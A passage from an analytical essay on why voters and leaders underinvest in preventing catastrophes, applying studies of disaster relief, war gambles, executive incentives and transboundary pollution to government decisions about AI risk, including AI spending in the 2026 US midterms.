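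Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for why voters did not reward prevention. Voters did not reward even projects that began and ended within one term, which suggests the problem was not that they credited the wrong president. Relief in the final year had about the same effect as earlier relief, which is evidence against short memories. Larger projects earned no more credit than small ones.

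Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, but not relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the study provides little evidence about whether voters would reward prevention spending that was paid directly to them. Healy and Malhotra concluded that "voters seem interested only in the cure", but their results are also consistent with voters simply liking to receive checks. Either explanation suggests that voters would not reward governments for testing AI models before release, since that is also a shared benefit.

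### Why sensible voters might distrust prevention

Voters could behave this way without being shortsighted. In *Preventing Prevention* (2019), Gailmard and Patty built a mathematical model in which rational voters know that their leaders spend too little on prevention, reelect them anyway, and would punish a leader who spent more.

The model in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann 2023) assumes that voters know what the government spent and whether a disaster happened, but not how likely the disaster was beforehand. It also assumes that they can't tell an honest politician from a corrupt one, who profits from prevention projects and therefore wants them whether or not they are needed.

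A simplified example shows how voters can come to punish prevention. Suppose that 20 of every 100 politicians are corrupt and always build a levee. The other 80 build one only if the danger is real, which it is one-fifth of the time, so 16 of them build. Voters then see 36 levees, 20 of them built by corrupt politicians. For a voter who knows nothing else about a politician, seeing a levee should raise the estimated chance of corruption from 20 percent to 56 percent, so it is reasonable to vote against politicians who build levees. Honest politicians can anticipate this. If half of those who see a real danger decide not to risk their jobs, only 8 honest politicians build, and the chance that a levee-builder is corrupt rises to 71 percent.

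Disaster relief arouses less suspicion because everyone can see the flood. Voters might be more suspicious of efforts to prevent AI catastrophes, because few of them can judge how dangerous an unreleased AI system is, and a licensing rule that makes the system safer could also protect large developers from new competitors. A leader acting on a genuine warning may look the same to them as one who has given in to capture, in which an industry or agency steers public policy toward its own interest.

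### What voters say they want

Healy and Malhotra inferred what voters wanted from how they voted, while Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) asked people directly in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021, during the coronavirus pandemic, and another 2,104 in 2023, after public attention had moved on. In the first survey, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also favored prevention. Respondents in the second survey had similar priorities.

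People often tell pollsters that they favor anything that sounds sensible, so Gilens and colleagues made prevention harder to support by reminding respondents that more spending might mean higher taxes. They also presented nine reasons to prioritize prevention and ten to prioritize relief. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support for prevention was 0.80 among people who had read only the case for it and 0.72 among those who had read both cases. The equivalent scores for relief were 0.61 and 0.55. Opposing arguments weakened support for each by a similar amount and left prevention ahead. The risk of corruption, which is central to Gailmard and Patty's model, was not among the reasons for choosing relief that respondents found most persuasive.

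In another test, which more closely resembled an election, respondents rated hypothetical governors, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention increased support for a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. It raised the share of people who would "definitely vote for" the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

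Gilens and colleagues then looked at real votes. They found 12 state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. State legislatures had put 11 of these to voters at general elections. Voters approved nine of the 11, or 82 percent, compared with 75 percent of all measures that legislatures put to voters at general elections over a similar period. One more defeat would have brought the approval rate for disaster measures below that average. Legislatures also choose when to hold these votes, sometimes just after a disaster. Still, the results show that many voters will pay for prevention when offered a specific proposal. Texans, for example, approved $800 million for flood protection.

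In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48 percent to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino emphasize that this is less than half, while Gilens and colleagues treat it as evidence of broad support. The second reading seems better because, by Bechtel and Mannino's figures, the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010. Preparedness therefore received about 3 percent of the total, and the median respondent wanted to give it about fifteen times that share.

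The support depended less on costs and benefits than economists would recommend. Respondents allocated an average of $44 million to preparedness, or about $5 million more if they had read that better preparation could have cut the damage from Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. In a second experiment, average support for a dam that would prevent $20 million of damage in a flood was 63 out of 100 when the dam cost $14 million and 68 when it cost $2 million.

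Bechtel and Mannino also found that people who had lived through disasters were no more supportive of preparedness than anyone else. Support was higher among more patient respondents. This gives some reason to doubt that a small AI accident would permanently increase support for preparedness among the people it affected, though an accident that became national news might influence many people who had not been harmed.

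### Wanting prevention without seeing it

The survey and election results are compatible if voters want prevention but seldom know which leaders have provided it. Gilens and colleagues told respondents exactly what each governor had done, so their surveys show how voters might respond with information that most of them probably lacked in the actual elections. A governor who hands out aid after a flood appears on television, while one who strengthens a dam may get a paragraph in the local newspaper.

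Voters may also doubt that prevention will work. Hartmann asked 810 people in flood-prone villages in southern Malawi to choose between hypothetical candidates for parliament. Candidates who worked hard on relief won more support than those who worked hard on a preparedness plan. But candidates whose plan had limited the flood damage won about as much support as those who donated money to the village afterwards. Hartmann told the villagers whether each candidate had a record of corruption, so the kind of suspicion in Gailmard and Patty's model is unlikely to explain the preference for relief. The villagers seem to have doubted that planning would achieve much, and to have changed their minds when told that it had. In a real election, they would rarely get such clear proof, because nobody can observe how bad the flood would have been without the plan.

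Politicians make this worse by misjudging what their voters want. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, state legislators generally believe the public cares more about relief than preparedness, and they are more willing to spend money on relief. A politician who expects no credit for prevention has little reason to publicize it, so voters hear less about it and give less credit for it.

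Governments can make some precautions visible. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States spent heavily on airport security, which every passenger sees. Healy and Malhotra suggest that airport security may have received too much attention. They also describe Project Impact, a federal program of the late 1990s that gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democratic vote held up 1.9 points better in participating counties than elsewhere. Those counties may have differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence that voters noticed. The next administration canceled the program in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The program may have helped limit the damage from that earthquake.

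A disaster can also draw people's attention to prevention, but usually only for a short time. In late 2006, a year after Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent named flood protection as their top concern. The difference between the two questions exaggerates the fall, but people had clearly begun to worry about other things.

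Katrina is also an exception to the rule that relief wins elections. The federal government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast, but the president's party still lost heavily in 2006 and 2008, partly because of the Iraq war and other issues. Healy and Malhotra think voters may also have remembered the slow, badly organized rescue, which dominated the news, rather than the money that came later. If they are right, fear of a highly visible failure could motivate a leader more than hope of credit for preventing one. That fear would favor preparing a response that looks competent rather than making a catastrophe less likely.

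### AI in the 2026 midterms

Americans' stated opinions on AI look much like their opinions on disasters. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 percent of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. The congressional elections of November 2026 were the first national test of whether such opinions could decide votes and whether the AI industry's spending could outweigh them.

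Much of that money went through super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. They belonged to two opposing networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. By June, the groups favoring safeguards had spent nearly $28 million and their opponents $22 million, according to Fortune (2026).

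The networks' biggest contest that month was a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had helped write New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Voters who wanted AI rules could choose either candidate, so the result is weak evidence about whether voters would reward a leader for caution.

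In the general election, Leading the Future's network spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for a Senate seat in South Carolina. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won. But most Republicans in the closest races lost, whether they were backed by the AI network that opposed strong regulation or the one that favored it. Their party probably mattered more than their position on AI. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) had also found no clear sign that candidates were winning or losing because of AI alone.

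The advertisements gave voters little chance to decide on AI. In the primaries, they rarely mentioned AI and talked about subjects such as immigration and health care instead (Political Bytes, 2026). By the fall, the networks were also avoiding close contests. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported in late October that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance experts told Sledge that the networks had realized how unpopular AI had become.

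Super PACs can still influence policy without changing many votes. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how the cryptocurrency industry spread small sums among candidates already certain to win, then advertised its success rate. White argues that much of the industry's power in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of being its next target. The same fear could discourage a politician from regulating AI even if most voters wanted regulation, since few voters would notice that it was missing. The losses of 2026 should have reduced that fear. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

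On the same day, voters gave a much clearer verdict on AI data centers, which they could see, rejecting them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) had named energy costs and jobs as voters' growing worries about AI, and a data center can affect people's electricity bills and the view from their homes. A politician who wanted to please these voters would oppose new data centers. That might slow AI development somewhat, unless developers built elsewhere, but it would do nothing to ensure that anyone tested the resulting models for dangerous abilities.

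### Election dates and share prices

Critics of relying on elections often object that leaders do not look far enough ahead. An American president serves four years, or eight with reelection. A harm due in thirty years will happen under a different president, and many of the people it will hurt are today too young to vote or not yet born.

This objection is weaker for AI if the danger is close. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an update in which all the authors expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The next US presidential election is in November 2028, so if these forecasts are right, the government that decides how cautiously to develop such systems could face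 voters who have already seen some of the consequences.

If AI becomes dangerous sooner, its benefits will probably arrive sooner too, and a president who expected it to cause an economic boom before the election would have more to lose from delaying it. The harm could also come long after the technology, for example if someone used a model released in 2027 to make a weapon in 2035. Even an earlier danger gives leaders little more reason to take precautions if voters never see what those precautions prevented. Voters in Healy and Malhotra's study gave no credit even for preparedness projects that fell entirely within one presidential term.

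Companies have an advantage over governments in dealing with distant harm because their owners can sell them. A farmer about to retire and sell the farm has a reason to preserve the soil for harvests that someone else will gather, because exhausting it would lower the farm's price. A president nearing the end of a final term has nothing similar to sell, although concern for the party or for a place in history might have some of the same effect.

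Share prices work the same way. If investors expect a company to lose $100 million in thirty years and discount the future at 7 percent a year, the loss takes about $13 million off the company's value today. Shareholders who plan to sell next week bear that cost as much as those who plan to keep their shares. Investors in AI look ahead, since they have paid high prices for developers that were still losing money.

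But the share price reflects only what the company will gain or lose. The retiring farmer's sale price falls if the soil is ruined, but not if fertilizer from the farm poisons a river that the next owner will never have to clean up. Similarly, a future AI disaster lowers a developer's share price by no more than the developer's own expected loss, even if voters stand to lose far more. If the danger is thirty years away, investors may give some weight to a small part of the harm while politicians ignore nearly all of it. If it is two years away, investors' longer outlook matters much less, and it matters more that voters would suffer more of the damage than investors would.

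Investors have a better reason than voters to find out about hidden risks. An investor who discovers that a company has neglected a serious danger can make money by betting that its shares will fall. A voter who spends a month studying the government's AI policy still has only one vote, which will almost certainly not change the result. But the investor profits only if the danger will cost the company money, so this incentive doesn't extend to risks that fall entirely on other people.

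## What do political leaders personally lose if a gamble fails?

A leader who takes a bad risk with AI may lose the next election, and in most democracies little worse can happen. Donald Trump lost the 2020 election during the coronavirus pandemic and regained the presidency in 2024. Naoto Kan, Japan's prime minister during the Fukushima accident, resigned within six months but stayed in parliament until 2024. Neither leader caused the disaster he faced, but American law would largely protect a president who did. The Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that nobody can sue a president for damages over official acts, and in 2024 it gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for them. Former leaders can also earn a lot. Bill and Hillary Clinton earned $140 million between 2007 and 2015, much of it from speeches, according to Democratic Audit's *It’s distasteful* (2016).

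Leaders elsewhere run greater personal risks. According to Democratic Audit, 23 percent of the sub-Saharan African rulers who lost power after the Cold War went into exile, about 8 percent went to jail and 5 percent died violently. Exile could be comfortable, however. Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, calls it a "golden parachute" for past rulers. Idi Amin, whose regime in Uganda killed perhaps 300,000 people, settled in a villa in Saudi Arabia.

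A political leader can lose office, reputation and, in some countries, liberty or life. Once a catastrophe is large enough that the leader would lose all of these, a catastrophe ten times larger adds nothing to the leader's personal loss. This is the political version of limited liability. In the decision rule, the leader's c shrinks as L grows, just as it does for a company that has already lost everything.

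### Why a leader in trouble takes bad bets

A leader who expects to lose office anyway may take a bad gamble, because failure would not add to that loss. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, traced the problem to how the public judges decisions about war. A president usually knows far more than the public about whether a war is worth fighting, so the public has to judge the decision by how the war turns out. As a result, it will sometimes remove a leader who made the best possible choice but was unlucky.

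The threat of removal helps deter leaders from starting reckless wars, but it can also keep them fighting wars that are going badly. Ending such a war means losing office, so the leader fights on even when well-informed citizens would want to stop. Forgiving leaders who give up would solve this problem, but it would make reckless wars safer for leaders to start.

The same could happen with AI. Suppose a president has promised the country a powerful AI system, and secret tests suggest that it is dangerous. Canceling it would leave the president with a 20 percent chance of keeping office. Releasing it would raise that chance to 60 percent if the system works and cut it to zero if it causes a catastrophe. If p is the probability of catastrophe, a president who cares only about staying in office will release the system when

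(1 − p) × 0.6 > 0.2

which is true for any risk below 67 percent. A more popular president might have an 80 percent chance of keeping office without the system and 90 percent if it works. That president will release it only if (1 − p) × 0.9 > 0.8, so the highest acceptable risk is 11 percent.

Neither president's calculation includes the size of the catastrophe. The system in the earlier examples might cause a $5 trillion loss, and society's limit for it was about 9 percent. The popular president's limit of 11 percent is close to that only by luck. With a possible loss ten times larger, society's limit fell to 1 percent, but the two presidents' limits would still be 67 and 11 percent.

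A secure leader can also be too careful. If success would raise the popular president's chances only from 80 to 82 percent, the limit would fall to about 2 percent, and the president would turn down systems that would leave society better off. Downs and Rocke looked for ways to deter this excessive passivity as well as aggression.

Leaders may gamble even when the public knows everything they know. In *Risky but Rational* by Goemans and Fey (2008), a leader needs the support of a majority of some group to stay in power, and each member's support depends on how a war turns out. If the group has 200 members, each with a 45 percent chance of supporting the leader, the model's formula gives the leader about a 24 percent chance of staying in power. If the leader instead chooses a strategy that is equally likely to raise every member's chance of support to 55 percent or lower it to 35 percent,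 the average is the same, but the leader's chance of staying in power rises to 39 percent. This is because a good result would probably secure a majority, while a bad one would only add to an already high chance of losing power.

For a leader who starts at 55 percent, a gamble between 45 and 65 percent would instead cut the chance of survival from 76 to 61 percent. So the same person could seek risks in a bad year and avoid them in a good one, with no change in temperament.

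Goemans and Fey apply this model to Germany in the First World War. By late 1916, the country's leaders were desperate for a peace settlement that would satisfy their supporters at home. They decided to let submarines attack merchant ships without restriction, knowing that this would probably bring the United States into the war. The United States joined the war, and Germany lost. Kaiser Wilhelm II fled to the Netherlands, where he lived in a country house until he died in 1941.

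### A leader's share of the gains and losses

Jackson and Morelli, in *Political Bias and War*, measure how far a leader's interests differ from the country's. They divide the leader's share of the gains from a war by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk, and call this ratio political bias. A leader who receives 2 percent of the gains and bears 2 percent of the losses has a bias of 1 and weighs the war as the country would. If the same leader bore only half a percent of the losses, the bias would be 4.

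Suppose two equally rich countries each have an even chance of winning a war. The war would destroy a tenth of each country's wealth, and the winner would take a fifth of the loser's original wealth. On average, each country would lose a tenth of its wealth, because the possible gain from winning and the possible loss from defeat cancel out. But a leader with a bias above 2 would still want to fight.

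In the decision rule for AI, political bias is b divided by c, and if there is nothing to win from rivals, only this ratio matters. A president who risks only a job is therefore no more certain to be reckless than a company with a small c, because the president may also have little to gain. But a leader with a bias of 4 would tolerate a 29 percent risk where society would tolerate 9 percent.

The leader's gains need not be money. Jackson and Morelli mention power, personal recognition, an easier reelection and benefits to friends' companies. Bias can also be less than 1, for example when a democratic leader expects a lost war to end a successful career. Elections may therefore make a leader more cautious than the country would want, if the leader has a good chance of reelection.

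Voters may prefer a biased leader. In the model, a country can gain from a leader who is unusually willing to fight, because other countries will pay more to avoid a war. When such payments are possible, at least one of two countries chooses a biased leader. Citizens of a country competing over AI might choose a risk-taker for the same reason.

### When punishment deters and when it does not

Whether harsher punishment makes leaders more careful depends on what triggers the punishment. The table shows the highest risk of catastrophe that each of the two presidents discussed earlier would accept if going to prison were as much worse than a quiet retirement as holding office is better.

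| | President with a 20% chance of keeping office | President with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| No prison | 67% | 11% |
| Prison only after a failed gamble | 25% | 5% |
| Prison after any loss of office | 67% | 11% |

The threat of prison deters a leader from gambling if playing safe would keep them out of prison. If every leader who loses office goes to prison, playing safe offers no protection, and the limits return to what they were without that threat.

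The history of wars fits this pattern. In *Fighting for Survival*, Goemans (2000) compared democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes, which fall between the two. Only leaders of mixed regimes were likely to lose power and also be exiled, imprisoned or killed after a moderate defeat as well as a disastrous one. They had no personal reason to accept a moderate defeat, so they fought on in the hope of avoiding defeat altogether. Wars that mixed regimes were losing lasted longer and killed more soldiers on both sides than other wars.

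In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) examined the fates of 2,130 leaders who held power between 1919 and 2003. Among those who left office under their country's normal rules, for example after an election or at the end of a fixed term, 8 percent suffered exile, prison or death within a year. Among those who left through a coup, a revolt or some other breach of the rules, 80 percent did. About 41 percent of this second group went into exile, 22 percent went to prison or house arrest, and 18 percent died.

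Defeat in war made a coup or revolt more likely but had no clear effect on a leader's risk of leaving office normally. Leaders who started international conflicts were less likely to lose power while the conflicts lasted, especially by force. A leader who fears a coup can send disloyal officers to the front, as Amin apparently did when Uganda invaded Tanzania in 1978. Goemans concludes that only leaders who fear violent removal have a reason to start a war for their own political survival. Leaders who can expect a peaceful retirement have more to lose. The statistics can't fully separate the effects of war from differences between leaders who choose it and those who don't, and an AI disaster might not provoke coups the way a military defeat does.

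It also matters whether people blame the leader. *The Decider's Dilemma* (Croco 2011) counts leaders as culpable if they were in power when a war began or took over during it from a political ally. The public is willing to punish culpable leaders for losing, and these leaders are more likely than others to achieve a favorable result. This could be because they try harder or because they refuse to stop while they are behind. Prorok found that in civil wars between 1980 and 2010, culpable leaders were less likely to end the fighting or make concessions, and more likely to reach an extreme outcome.

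A state AI project would probably create the same problem. The president who launched it would suffer politically from admitting that it had become too dangerous, while a successor from another party could shut it down and blame the previous president. A president would usually face less blame when regulating a company's project, unless that president had promoted the company as a national champion.

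### Do autocrats have more to lose?

An autocrat who expects to rule for another twenty years has more to lose than a president with two years left, and is more likely to be in power when a slow danger arrives. An autocrat who loses power may also face prison or death. Both considerations should make a secure autocrat cautious. If an autocrat has a 95 percent chance of staying in power and a successful AI system would raise it only to 97 percent, the highest acceptable risk of failure is about 2 percent.

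Autocrats need to please fewer people than democratic leaders do. Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out in 2003, starts from the number of supporters a leader needs to stay in power. A leader who needs only a few can buy their loyalty with money and privileges. A leader who needs millions can't afford to pay them all well, so has to provide things that benefit everyone.

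Suppose the government of a country with 200 million people can spend $10 billion on AI safety, and the program would be worth $200 to each person, or $40 billion in total. An autocrat who depends on 1,000 supporters could instead give each of them $10 million, which they would much prefer. A democratic leader who depends on 70 million voters could give each of them only about $143, so those voters should prefer the safety program. This assumes that voters can see what the program is worth, which they often can't when it prevents disasters.

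Autocrats can also hide some failures. The president in the earlier example had an 80 percent chance of keeping office, which success would raise to 90 percent. If half of all failures stayed secret and did the president no political harm, the highest risk of failure the president would accept would rise from 11 to 20 percent. No government could hide a catastrophe that killed millions, but it might hide smaller accidents that would have warned people of the danger.

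Researchers disagree about whether the results of a war affect the careers of democratic leaders or autocrats more, according to *War outcomes and leader tenure*, a 2016 article. It argues that both sides have overlooked whether people blame the leader for the war and whether the country's institutions leave the leader vulnerable to removal. If that is right, "autocracy" is too broad to predict how much risk a government will take with AI. An autocrat who answers to a committee of powerful colleagues might have more to fear from a failure than one who has driven such colleagues out.

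### How secure is China's leader?

Xi Jinping has led China since 2012, and its legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018. He could therefore still be in power when the consequences of today's decisions about AI arrive. Outsiders can't easily tell how secure his position is. In October 2025 the Communist Party expelled nine senior generals, including He Weidong, a vice chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces. The expulsions are consistent with a leader who has no serious rivals and so should avoid large gambles, but also with one who fears his rivals and might therefore accept such gambles.

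The pandemic also provides mixed evidence. From 2020 to 2022, China's government accepted heavy economic costs to suppress the virus, as a leader with much to protect might do. It then dropped most of its controls within a few weeks in December 2022, after street protests and with outbreaks spreading, although many of the oldest citizens had not had a booster shot. Outside researchers have estimated that one to two million people died in the wave that followed. The legislature still unanimously gave Xi a third term as president in March 2023. The party had replaced lower-level officials in 2020, including its chiefs in Wuhan and the surrounding province, over their handling of the first outbreak.

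At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi said that AI brings unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and asked for systems to give early warning and respond to emergencies. The meeting also called for self-reliance in AI chips and software. These public statements show that the dangers of AI are being discussed at the top of the government, but they don't show how much risk Xi would accept for a system that promised a large advantage.

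### What executives stand to lose

The founders of AI companies often have far more money at stake than any elected leader. Someone who owns 2 percent of a company worth $965 billion has $19 billion on paper and would lose nearly all of it if a catastrophe ruined the company. The share price of a listed company would fall within hours, while a president might not face voters for two years.

Founders also have more to gain. If a successful release would make a founder's shares worth 20 percent more, a founder who cared only about their expected value would accept a risk of up to 17 percent. If success would triple their value, the limit would be 67 percent, the same as for the president in trouble. Anthropic's value rose about sixteenfold in little more than a year, so founders and investors have reason to hope for a tripling. A founder who already has more money than they could spend might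 care less about tripling it than about keeping it. Some executives also have little of this incentive. Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI. An executive in that position risks roughly what a politician does, which is a powerful job and a reputation.

A company's board can dismiss its chief executive at any time, which is usually much easier than removing a president. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but employees and investors forced his return within five days. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he is harder to remove than most elected leaders.

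Executives can also be sued or prosecuted. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen, about $95 billion, for failing to prevent the Fukushima accident. None of them could have paid more than a tiny fraction of that, and a higher court overturned the order in 2025. Japanese courts also acquitted the TEPCO executives who stood trial on criminal charges.

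Executives of a failing company have the same reason to gamble as an unpopular president. During the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, many insolvent lenders stayed open and made riskier investments. Success could have saved them, and if they failed, the government's deposit insurance would cover much of the loss. The crisis cost taxpayers about $124 billion. An AI developer running out of money could similarly release a system that a more profitable competitor would hold back.

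### Duty and a place in history

All these calculations treat leaders as if they wanted only power or money. Many leaders say they are moved by duty, and most would presumably be horrified to cause a catastrophe. One way to test how much these motives matter is to compare leaders who can't run again with leaders who still need votes. If duty were enough to keep leaders careful, the two groups should behave much alike.

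Democracies rarely fight each other, but in 2014 the economists Paola Conconi, Nicolas Sahuguet and Maurizio Zanardi found that democracies whose leaders faced binding term limits were as prone to conflict as autocracies. In countries that allowed two terms, conflicts were less common in a leader's first term than in the second. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found in 2011 that Brazilian mayors who could run again misappropriated 27 percent less public money than those who could not. The prospect of reelection improves conduct, but these studies don't show that duty has no effect. Most leaders in their final term neither start a war nor steal, and duty may be one of the reasons.

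Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary in 1983 that a television film about nuclear war had left him "greatly depressed". In 1987, he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles. He could no longer run for re-election, although the treaty was popular and could have helped his party.

Caring about their place in history can push leaders toward risk as well as caution. Jackson and Morelli count personal recognition among a leader's gains from war, and this gain would increase political bias. In 2013 David Henderson and Zachary Gochenour compared historians' rankings of American presidents with the share of the population that died in wars during each presidency. Presidents with more war deaths tended to rank higher, even after the researchers controlled for other factors. Historians may simply admire presidents who led the country through great crises,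 but even then a president has little reason to expect fame for preventing one. Unlike voters, historians can eventually read the secret files, so a president who canceled a dangerous AI system might get credit decades later if historians concluded from the files that the danger had been real.

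## Do states count harm to foreigners and future generations?

Foreigners and future generations have no say in choosing a country's leaders, although that country's use of AI could harm them. If leaders act mainly to keep voters' support, harm to anyone else is an externality that they have little reason to prevent. Climate policy provides unusually clear evidence of whether states count such harm, because the US government has estimated the damage from US emissions and has changed whose losses it counts several times.

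### The price of a ton of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the money value of the damage from emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide. Economists use models to estimate how much warming the extra ton will cause and what that warming will cost over many years in lost crops, damaged property and energy bills. They convert these future losses into today's money. US agencies have used such estimates since 2008 to judge whether rules that cut emissions are worth their cost (Congressional Research Service, *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, 2025).

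A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it enters the air, and most of that damage happens outside the country that emitted it. The Obama administration counted damage worldwide. In 2017 the first Trump administration told agencies to follow older guidance, which focused on damage within the United States. GAO's *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a study by Congress's audit office, compares the two approaches using the same models and a discount rate of 3 percent a year. It estimates that a ton emitted in 2020 would do $50 of damage worldwide and $7 within the United States.

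Suppose new equipment would prevent emissions at a cost of $20 a ton. A government would require the equipment if it counted everyone's losses, but not if it counted only American losses. In the decision rule, the United States has a c of 7/50, or 14 percent, for its own carbon. That is slightly less than the 16 percent of the losses from a $5 trillion cyberattack that the owners of Ball's ruined company would bear. Companies look no better on carbon, since an unregulated company that burns coal bears almost none of the damage.

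Supporters of the global figure argue that disasters abroad also hurt Americans, and that other countries are more likely to cut their emissions if the United States cuts its own. Opponents think federal rules should focus on domestic effects, and doubt that other countries would respond with cuts of their own. Both sides base these arguments on what is good for Americans, without counting harm to foreigners, such as the flooding of a village in Bangladesh, as important in itself.

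The Biden administration resumed counting worldwide losses, and in 2023 it estimated the damage from a ton emitted in 2030 at between $140 and $380. President Trump withdrew the government's estimates on his first day back in office in January 2025. That May, Clark (2025), who then ran the White House office that reviews regulations, told federal agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* that the government no longer had a standard figure. They were to consider only domestic effects unless the law required more. Even if a court made them measure emissions, they were not to put a money value on the damage.

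Clark's reason was that the estimates were too uncertain, because they rely on quantities such as the extent of human influence on the climate and the growth of the world economy. The economist Michael Greenstone, who helped introduce the social cost of carbon into US policy, told the journalist Lisa Friedman that "feelings, not facts" would now guide the government. Uncertainty is a good reason to use a range of figures, but leaving the damage out has the same effect as valuing it at zero, which is outside every official range since 2010. Leaving it out also ignores the $7 of damage that falls on Americans, so indifference to foreigners alone can't explain the policy.

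The effects soon appeared in individual rules. In June 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed repealing carbon limits on power plants without putting any price on the extra climate damage (Chemnick, 2025, *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*). In February 2026, it ended all greenhouse gas standards for new vehicles, which it estimated would save Americans more than $1.3 trillion (EPA, 2026, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*).

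To do this, the agency reinterpreted the Clean Air Act. It now holds that the relevant section covers only pollution that causes local or regional harm, and that emissions from new American vehicles are too small to matter to the global climate. Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026), in *Eliminating the Foundation*, point out that the section does not mention local or regional exposure and that the Supreme Court rejected similar arguments in 2007. The Court found that American vehicles made a "meaningful contribution" to the problem, and observed that agencies usually reduce very large problems gradually. If regulators could ignore any source too small to matter by itself, they could ignore almost every contributor to a shared danger, including each AI developer in a crowded race.

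Americans may also lose from these repeals. *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, a series by the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, estimates that the vehicle repeal will cost Americans more than $800 billion over about 25 years. It finds that the costs of the power-plant repeal could exceed the benefits by about $1.5 trillion. Both repeals will also increase ordinary air pollution, which causes illness and early death. Resources for the Future values that harm at about another $780 billion, and much of it will fall on people living near the roads and power plants.

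### Pollution near the border

A government may say in its official cost estimates whose losses it counts, but pollution measurements show what it actually allows. In 2002 the economist Hilary Sigman used United Nations data from river monitoring stations to test whether countries tolerate more pollution when it is about to flow into another country. She used a measure of sewage and other organic waste, which travels far enough to cross a border but breaks down further downstream. At stations just upstream of international borders, she found levels more than 40 percent higher than at similar stations elsewhere. The effect appeared mainly outside the European Union (EU), whose members have laws and courts in common.

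Rivers may be more polluted near borders simply because border regions have more factories or fewer sewage plants. The economists Molly Lipscomb and Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak avoided this problem by studying Brazil, which repeatedly split its counties into smaller ones. The same stretch of river could be in the middle of a county one year and next to a border a few years later. They combined about 9,000 measurements from 321 stations with maps of the changing borders. Pollution rose by 2.3 percent for every kilometer closer a river came to the point where it left the county, and faster over the last few kilometers.

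But splitting counties did not make Brazil's rivers dirtier overall. Lipscomb and Mobarak suggest that the new counties brought larger local budgets, which paid for enough cleanup to offset the extra pollution at the borders.

In the United States, the political scientists James Monogan, David Konisky and Neal Woods compared the locations of large air polluters with those of facilities that produce hazardous waste, which the wind does not carry away. The air polluters were significantly more likely to be near the downwind edge of a state, where much of the smoke would drift across the border. The pattern was strongest for plants that released toxic chemicals.

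Private companies cause much of this pollution, but a factory's owner gains nothing directly from having the smoke land in the next state. The factory's location matters to the owner mainly if officials there are more lenient or the people who would complain vote elsewhere. So these studies are better evidence about governments than about companies. They also cover places where a higher authority could have intervened, as Brazil's national government could with its counties. No government has that authority over the countries developing advanced AI.

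### The Marshall Islands

The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. Their combined yield was about 108 megatons, roughly 7,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. From 1947 the United States governed the islands on behalf of the United Nations, and it had promised to protect the inhabitants' health and land. The islanders could not vote in American elections.

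The US Navy moved 167 people off Bikini Atoll in 1946 and about 145 off Enewetak the following year. On March 1, 1954, a nuclear test called Castle Bravo exploded with a force of 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers had expected. Fallout reached the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utrik, and American forces took more than two days to evacuate everyone, around 240 people. The islanders asked the United Nations to stop the tests, but the United States continued them for four more years.

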